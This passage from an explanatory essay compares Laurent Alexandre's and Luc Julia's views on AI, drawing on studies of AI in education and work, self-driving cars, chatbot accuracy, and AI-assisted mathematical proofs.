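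Alexandre's own think tank, Institut Sapiens, has published a different diagnosis from his. *Pour que chacun devienne maître de son* (2019) describes talented young people who rule out a course or a profession as "not for me", and calls for action so that social origin does not decide their future.

His biological remedy looks weak beside ordinary schooling. *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani et al., 2019) estimated that choosing among ten embryos with the genetic scores of the time, which add up the small effects of many genes, would yield a gain of about 2.5 IQ points. That is within the range that Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found for one more year of education. Better scores would raise the figure, but they would have to improve enormously to meet Alexandre's demand that the school of 2050 make every child as intelligent as ChatGPT, especially as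 he also says that ChatGPT's IQ rises by three points a month.

### Whether AI helps the strong or the weak

Alexandre's theory depends on AI helping able people more than others. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), one of the largest workplace studies of AI, found the reverse. It followed more than 5,000 customer-support agents as their employer introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. The agents resolved about 15% more problems an hour on average. Less skilled and less experienced agents gained about 30%, while the best gained little speed and lost a little quality. The assistant had learned from the best agents' conversations, so it passed some of their know-how to the others.

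AI widened the gap among small-business owners in Kenya. Otis and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, gave some owners an AI adviser. Owners who had been doing well improved their results by about 15%, while those who had been doing badly did about 8% worse. Unlike a support agent, who gets a suggested reply to a particular question, a business owner has to choose what to ask and judge whether the advice is good. Alexandre is probably right that this favours people with good judgement.

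So the effect depends on the job. Neither team measured IQ, and both tested assistants much weaker than the agents of 2026, which can carry out long tasks alone. Even if a tool helps beginners do their work, employers may still choose not to hire them, as the American employment figures for young workers suggest.

### *Ne faites plus d'études* and the teachers

In 2025 Alexandre and Babeau used the argument to advise young people to teach themselves instead of taking long degrees. De Pape introduces the book by claiming that the financial advantage of a degree has disappeared. French graduates have long been fairly well protected from unemployment, so a young person would want strong evidence before acting on that claim.

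The advice also conflicts with Alexandre's own premises. He has called a high IQ the main defence in the world to come, and more education raises IQ, although most of the evidence concerns school rather than university. Self-teaching suits people who already learn easily. In 2018 he told Bloëdt that having to relearn everything every seven years is pleasant for the elite and "completely panicking" for people of more modest ability. Those people would have to do this with fewer teachers if they followed his book's advice.

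On the radio station Europe 1 in October 2025, Alexandre said that ChatGPT was the best teacher he had ever had. François Félix replied in *(Dés)apprendre avec l'intelligence artificielle générative ?*, an essay on the teaching site of a secondary school in Nyon, Switzerland. He argues that Alexandre can use a chatbot well only because the education he had before chatbots existed taught him to check an answer, compare it with others and pick out what he needs. Félix says pupils who start with the chatbot would never build those skills.

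As evidence, Félix cites an MIT experiment by Kosmyna and colleagues in which 54 adults wrote essays over four months with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no help, while electrodes recorded their brain activity. Those who had no help showed 79 active connections, compared with 42 for the ChatGPT users. Minutes after writing, 83% of the ChatGPT users could not accurately recall what they had written, compared with about 10% of those who had no help. In the last session some participants switched conditions, and those who went from no help to ChatGPT showed a peak of brain activity. Félix concludes that AI is useful once a pupil's own work is well under way.

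The memory result is striking, but the experiment doesn't support everything Félix concludes from it. The participants were adults, and only 18 of them took part in the final session. Someone who hands over part of a task will also naturally show less brain activity while doing it, which is not evidence of lasting harm.

A trial with nearly a thousand secondary pupils in Turkey is better evidence (Bastani and colleagues, 2025, *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*). Some pupils practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, some with a version that gave hints prepared with teachers, and the rest without AI. Both chatbot groups did much better than the rest during practice. In an exam without the tools, pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI, while those who had used the version with hints did about as well as them.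 Félix is right, then, that a chatbot can replace learning, but the design of the tool makes a large difference.

Other teachers defend the courses that the book attacks. Video Highlight's *L'IA rend la prépa et les écoles inutiles ?* summarises a debate between Babeau and Olivier Sarfati, who teaches in a *classe préparatoire*, an intensive course that prepares students for the entrance exams of France's elite schools. Sarfati argued that these classes develop the skills people need today.

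Similar advice in the United States has met a similar response. Axios' *Tech's new pitch for college* (2026) reports that Elon Musk, Alex Karp and Peter Thiel are challenging the four-year degree and in some cases building their own programmes. David Deming, an economist and dean at Harvard, objected that companies have an interest in training people for something very specific. Alexandre's own claim that no narrow specialist will withstand AI supports this objection.

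The geneticist Courtier and the AI researcher Devillers (2023) reject the idea that today's technologies are too complex for ordinary citizens to understand, and they want better public education about these technologies. They see the speed of technology as a reason to study more, because they expect people with advanced knowledge and a critical mind to cope better with disinformation and change.

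The main reply is in the book's subtitle, "Learning differently in the age of AI", which is much milder than its title. Alexandre has since moved closer to the subtitle. In Atlantico's *L'IA peut-elle sauver l'école, les profs et les élèves* (2026), he refuses to set school against AI and calls AI the best teacher in the world, provided that schools demand more of their pupils. Félix could accept that condition, but he and Alexandre still disagree about whether children should first learn to read, write and reason without AI. The Turkish results also give Alexandre reason to specify which kind of AI he means.

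Alexandre also wants universities to redesign their courses, which is very different from telling students not to attend them. In the 2026 interview *Les politiques sont perdus face à l'IA*, he complains that university leaders discuss the future of French universities without mentioning AI. Chudeau and Calvez (2026) do address AI in *Création, diffusion et acquisition des connaissances*, a parliamentary report for which the higher education minister gave evidence. They treat it as a challenge to the foundations of the education system, but describe its use in teaching as largely experimental or dependent on the initiative of individual teachers. They also find gaps in teacher training, so Alexandre's complaint about slow preparation is partly justified.

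## The disagreement between Alexandre and Luc Julia

The parliamentary mission led by Chudeau and Calvez also heard from Luc Julia, a French-American engineer who rejects the first step of Alexandre's argument. Julia sees today's AI as a set of useful statistical tools that its promoters oversell.

### Julia's career and the row over Siri

Julia was born in Toulouse, took a doctorate at Télécom Paris and joined SRI International, a Californian research institute, in 1994, according to Télécom Paris' *Luc Julia, world-renowned expert in artificial intelligence, joins Groupe Renault*. Thinkers50's *Luc Julia* lists later senior jobs at Hewlett-Packard, Apple and Samsung, then chief scientific officer at the carmaker Renault from 2021. He left Renault around December 2025. La Lettre's *Comment François Provost efface l'héritage IA de Luc Julia chez Renault* (2026) reports that he left amid disagreement,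 that he got on less well with the new chief executive than with the previous one, and that Renault has since abolished his post.

Julia is usually introduced as the co-creator of Siri. He gives a more precise account in Welcome to the Jungle's *The One Who Co-created Siri* (2020). In 1997, before Google existed, he and his colleagues at SRI began work on a voice assistant so that people could search the internet by speaking. He later left to found start-ups, and was not part of the company Siri when his former colleague Adam Cheyer created it in 2007. Apple bought the company in 2010, and Cheyer asked him to come back and run Siri there. He had to build a system for an expected 300 million users, when the original company had served about 150,000.

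In August 2025 Thibaut Giraud, who makes philosophy videos on YouTube under the name Monsieur Phi, attacked Julia's CV and the technical claims he had made at a Senate hearing. The newspaper Libération looked into the criticism and found it partly exaggerated.

That verdict seems right about Siri. Julia wrote core patents with Cheyer, according to Thinkers50, and nearly five years before the video he had said publicly that he was not part of the 2007 company. The page *Luc Julia* from the speakers' agency Speak Out UK also carries warm praise signed "Adam, Co-founder of Siri", though the agency sells Julia's talks and the praise is for his coding and leadership. "Co-creator" is fair for the assistant of the 1990s but looser for the iPhone product, which others developed for years without him. A profile in Maddyness blurs the difference by crediting Julia with creating, in 1997, the patents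 that "would become Siri".

He does exaggerate elsewhere. In the 2020 interview he said Hewlett-Packard had sold about 80 million of his team's connected printers in their first year, but the company was then selling only around 50 million printers of all kinds a year.

None of this affects whether he is right about AI. Giraud's complaints about the technical claims matter more.

### What "AI does not exist" means

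Julia published *L'intelligence artificielle n'existe pas* ("Artificial intelligence does not exist") in early 2019, while he was at Samsung. His case there and in later interviews comes down to four steps:

1. Human intelligence is broad.
2. AI systems are statistical tools, each built for a set task.
3. So they neither understand nor create.
4. So fear of them is misplaced.

The title is mostly an objection to the term "artificial intelligence". According to ActuIA, a French news site about AI, Julia distinguishes "Hollywood" AI from real AI, which he would rather call "augmented intelligence". The journalist Colombain (2019) explains the objection in *L’intelligence artificielle n’existe pas et la voiture autonome n’existera jamais*, writing that the computer scientists John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky needed research money in 1956 and chose a name that would win support. The term first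 appeared in a 1955 funding proposal, which gives the story some support, but a name chosen to attract money can still describe something real.

This part of the dispute has no practical consequences, because switching to the term "augmented intelligence" would not change whether Alexandre's forecasts about programmers and radiologists are right. Even Alexandre's co-author Babeau prefers to use "intelligence" to mean only information processing, which is close to Julia's view.

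The second step can be tested, and it was a good description of AI in 2019. One program could beat the world's best Go players and another could recognise tumours, but neither could do the other's task or hold a conversation. In the 2020 interview Julia predicted that there would be no general AI but "a bunch of assistants in every domain", with one for medicine and another for transport. Large language models have since developed in the opposite direction, and a single model now writes software, translates contracts and discusses a patient's symptoms. Julia could answer that it still performs only one task, predicting the next piece of text. That describes how the model was first trained, but employers care about the range of work it can do afterwards.

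In the third step, Julia infers what a system can do from how it is built. He told Welcome to the Jungle that if anyone ever creates something close to human intelligence, "it won't be achieved through math". He thought biology might achieve it, but that building a brain would take a very long time because we don't understand our own. This assumes that engineers have to copy the brain, but language models do many of the same jobs, and nobody designed them from a theory of the brain. Models often pass tests of understanding if the word means applying an idea correctly to a new case, but no exam can establish whether they have understanding in the sense of conscious experience.

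Even if the third step were true, the fourth would not follow. Chudeau and Calvez say translators and dubbing actors are especially vulnerable to generative AI, and software can replace a dubbing actor without understanding the film. Alexandre's economic argument also requires only that machines do acceptable work very cheaply, not that they understand it.

### The exchange from 2019 to 2026

Books, interviews and hearings document the dispute between Alexandre and Julia. Their views were closer in 2019 than they appear now. Alexandre was still reassuring doctors about AI and had left worries about conscious machines for later, and Julia could have accepted most of that. The gap widened after ChatGPT's release, when Alexandre shortened his timetable and Julia largely kept to his position.

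Julia restated his position in early 2025, before a conference in Luxembourg. The headline of his Delano interview, *There's no point in developing these big 'things' like OpenAI* (2025), sums up his view of very large models. The parliamentary mission then heard him alone, as one of its first witnesses. Its chronological list of witnesses still gives his Renault title. Alexandre appeared much later, in a round table with Babeau and the philosopher and former education minister Luc Ferry, so he and Julia did not face each other there.

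Alexandre's session was on 7 April 2026, according to the website Mind Map IA, which has an unsigned summary of a clip from it. He criticised Julia by name for being too reassuring about what AI can do, and called for an end to "the denial". He argued that AI already surpasses experts at several kinds of intellectual work, above all programming, and that playing this down leads people to plan their careers badly and governments to choose the wrong policies.

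Alexandre had a stronger argument than Julia on programming, and METR's time horizons support him. His career advice needs more evidence, since the employment studies from 2026 show mixed results.

The mission's report was published in July and did not take a side. In his foreword, Chudeau called AI a formidable tool for augmenting human abilities, which is close to Julia's vocabulary, and wrote that its power is multiplying at considerable speed, which is closer to Alexandre's. The recommendations include letting pupils use generative AI in class from about age eleven and making AI modules compulsory for all students. Those modules presuppose that young people still go to university, contrary to the title of the book that had brought Alexandre and Babeau to the hearing.

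### The car that would never exist

Colombain's 2019 headline quotes Julia as saying that the self-driving car "will never exist". Whether he was wrong depends on which car he meant.

Engineers grade automation in levels. A level 4 car drives itself with nobody at the wheel, but only in certain areas or conditions. A level 5 car could go anywhere a human driver could. In French debate at the time, people often reserved the term "self-driving car" for level 5. Scholly (2019), in *La voiture autonome... mais pas tout de suite !*, for example, defined the "true" self-driving car this way. He ran a motoring association and was also complaining about premature promises, so it is reasonable to read Julia's words in the same way.

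If Julia meant any car without a driver, he was wrong. In a French policy paper, Matagne (2026) describes level 4 cars with remote supervision as a technical and commercial reality in the United States and China, though not yet in Europe. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (Fortune, 2026) reports that the American company Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week in November 2026. By Waymo's own analysis, its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles.

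If he meant level 5, he has not been refuted. That same month California barred Waymo from freeways after several of its cars entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt. The ability to handle unusual situations like this separates level 5 from level 4.

If Julia's prediction is read as applying only to level 5, it can still be defended, but it is much less useful. "Never" has no deadline, so the prediction can only be proved wrong. It is also little help to a taxi driver in San Francisco, who can be replaced by a car that couldn't cope with a mountain track in the snow.

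### How often chatbots are wrong

Julia has told audiences that ChatGPT is right only about 64% of the time. The figure probably comes from *A Multitask, Multilingual, Multimodal Evaluation of ChatGPT* (Bang and colleagues, 2023), which reported an average accuracy of 63.41%.

The researchers gave an early version of ChatGPT small sets of test questions in ten categories of reasoning, such as deduction, common sense and reasoning about space, and averaged the scores. Easier or harder categories would have changed the average. They dealt with hallucinations separately. The number is real, but it measures a long-outdated model's reasoning on selected puzzles, not how often ChatGPT answers people correctly. It is of little use for estimating the chance that a chatbot will get someone's question wrong today.

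It can't be a general error rate for the models of 2026 either. Suppose a task has ten steps, each step has to be right, and a model gets each one right 64% of the time. Its chance of completing the task is:

0.64¹⁰ ≈ 0.01

That is about 1%. The calculation underestimates real models, because they can correct some of their mistakes. But programming work that would take a skilled person a whole day involves far more than ten steps, and the best models often finish it.

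Alexandre makes the opposite mistake when he says that the hallucination rate "is disappearing". Chudeau and Calvez found in July 2026 that chatbots' answers to questions about the news were still far from consistently reliable. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (NPR, 2026) reports a test of seven chatbots on practical questions about voting in the American midterm elections. In October, 14% of the answers were wrong or out of date. The rate was about one in ten for ChatGPT and one in three for Claude, although Anthropic, Claude's maker, said some safeguards may have been inactive during part of the test.

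An out-of-date answer isn't necessarily a hallucination, and election rules are a hard subject because they change and differ from place to place. Still, a voter sent to the wrong polling station has a problem whatever the cause. A single percentage for "AI" leaves out most of this detail. The same generation of models that proves theorems can get a registration deadline wrong, so the rate is only useful when the model, the subject and the date are stated.

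### Creativity and mathematics

According to Thinkers50, Julia's 2026 book *The AI Illusion: Why Machines Aren't Creative* contrasts the technical reality of generative AI with its promoters' exaggerated claims and covers the technology's social and environmental harms.

The philosopher Margaret Boden defined a creative idea as one that is new, surprising and valuable. Mathematics is a good place to apply that definition, because an open problem has no known answer to copy and other people can check a proof. AI solved several famous ones in 2026:

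- In May an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had made in 1946, about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (The Decoder, 2026).
- By July the model Fable had helped to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an old claim about when one system of polynomial equations can be reversed by another. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, noted that it is very quick to check and highly unlikely to turn up by brute force.
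- In October OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the best solution to many hard problems. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on it for years, said the proof invents a completely new construction, as Scott Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse*.

In November the Riemann hypothesis, about how the prime numbers are distributed, was also proved with AI.

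Moshkovitz's remark is the most damaging to Julia, because an expert on the problem should have recognised the pieces if machines could only rearrange what people had already written. Most human proofs are also new combinations of known mathematics, so describing the machine's proof that way does not set it apart from them. A defender of Julia could say that people chose the problems and that the machine did not care about the answer. That may be true, but then "creative" means having motives of one's own, and the claim is no longer about what machines can produce.

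Julia's claim is easier to defend in the arts, where there is no equivalent of a proof checker and people value a work partly for who made it and why. Chudeau and Calvez list standardised, dehumanised art among the risks of generative AI. Large numbers of similar songs would support his view of how people mostly use these tools, but would not show that the tools can do nothing else.

The mathematical results also count against Julia's view that there is no point in building very large models, since companies that build such models produced them. A firm that wants to sort invoices may well not need a model that large. Julia's environmental objection is also unaffected, because it is fair to ask how much electricity even a correct proof is worth. He said in 2020 that AI had become "too easy": engineers throw data and processors at a problem, and nobody notices the heat because the machines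 are in a distant data centre.

### What they agree on

Both men want people to use AI, and Julia is not pessimistic about what it will do. In 2020 he expected machine learning to help decode DNA and "fix things" in medicine, which is consistent with Alexandre's views. They both like start-ups. Julia was pleased to report that 60% of students at French engineering schools wanted to found or join one, and Alexandre says he would do the same in their place.

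Both also accept some regulation, for different reasons. Julia thought rules would eventually be needed to limit the use of energy and computing power. Alexandre's more recent concern is keeping AI itself under human control.

Alexandre and Julia speak about France in very different tones, but the facts they point to are compatible. In 2018 Julia opened an AI laboratory in Paris for Samsung, a Korean company, because he thinks French engineers are very good. Alexandre complains that France has become a digital colony of foreign giants.
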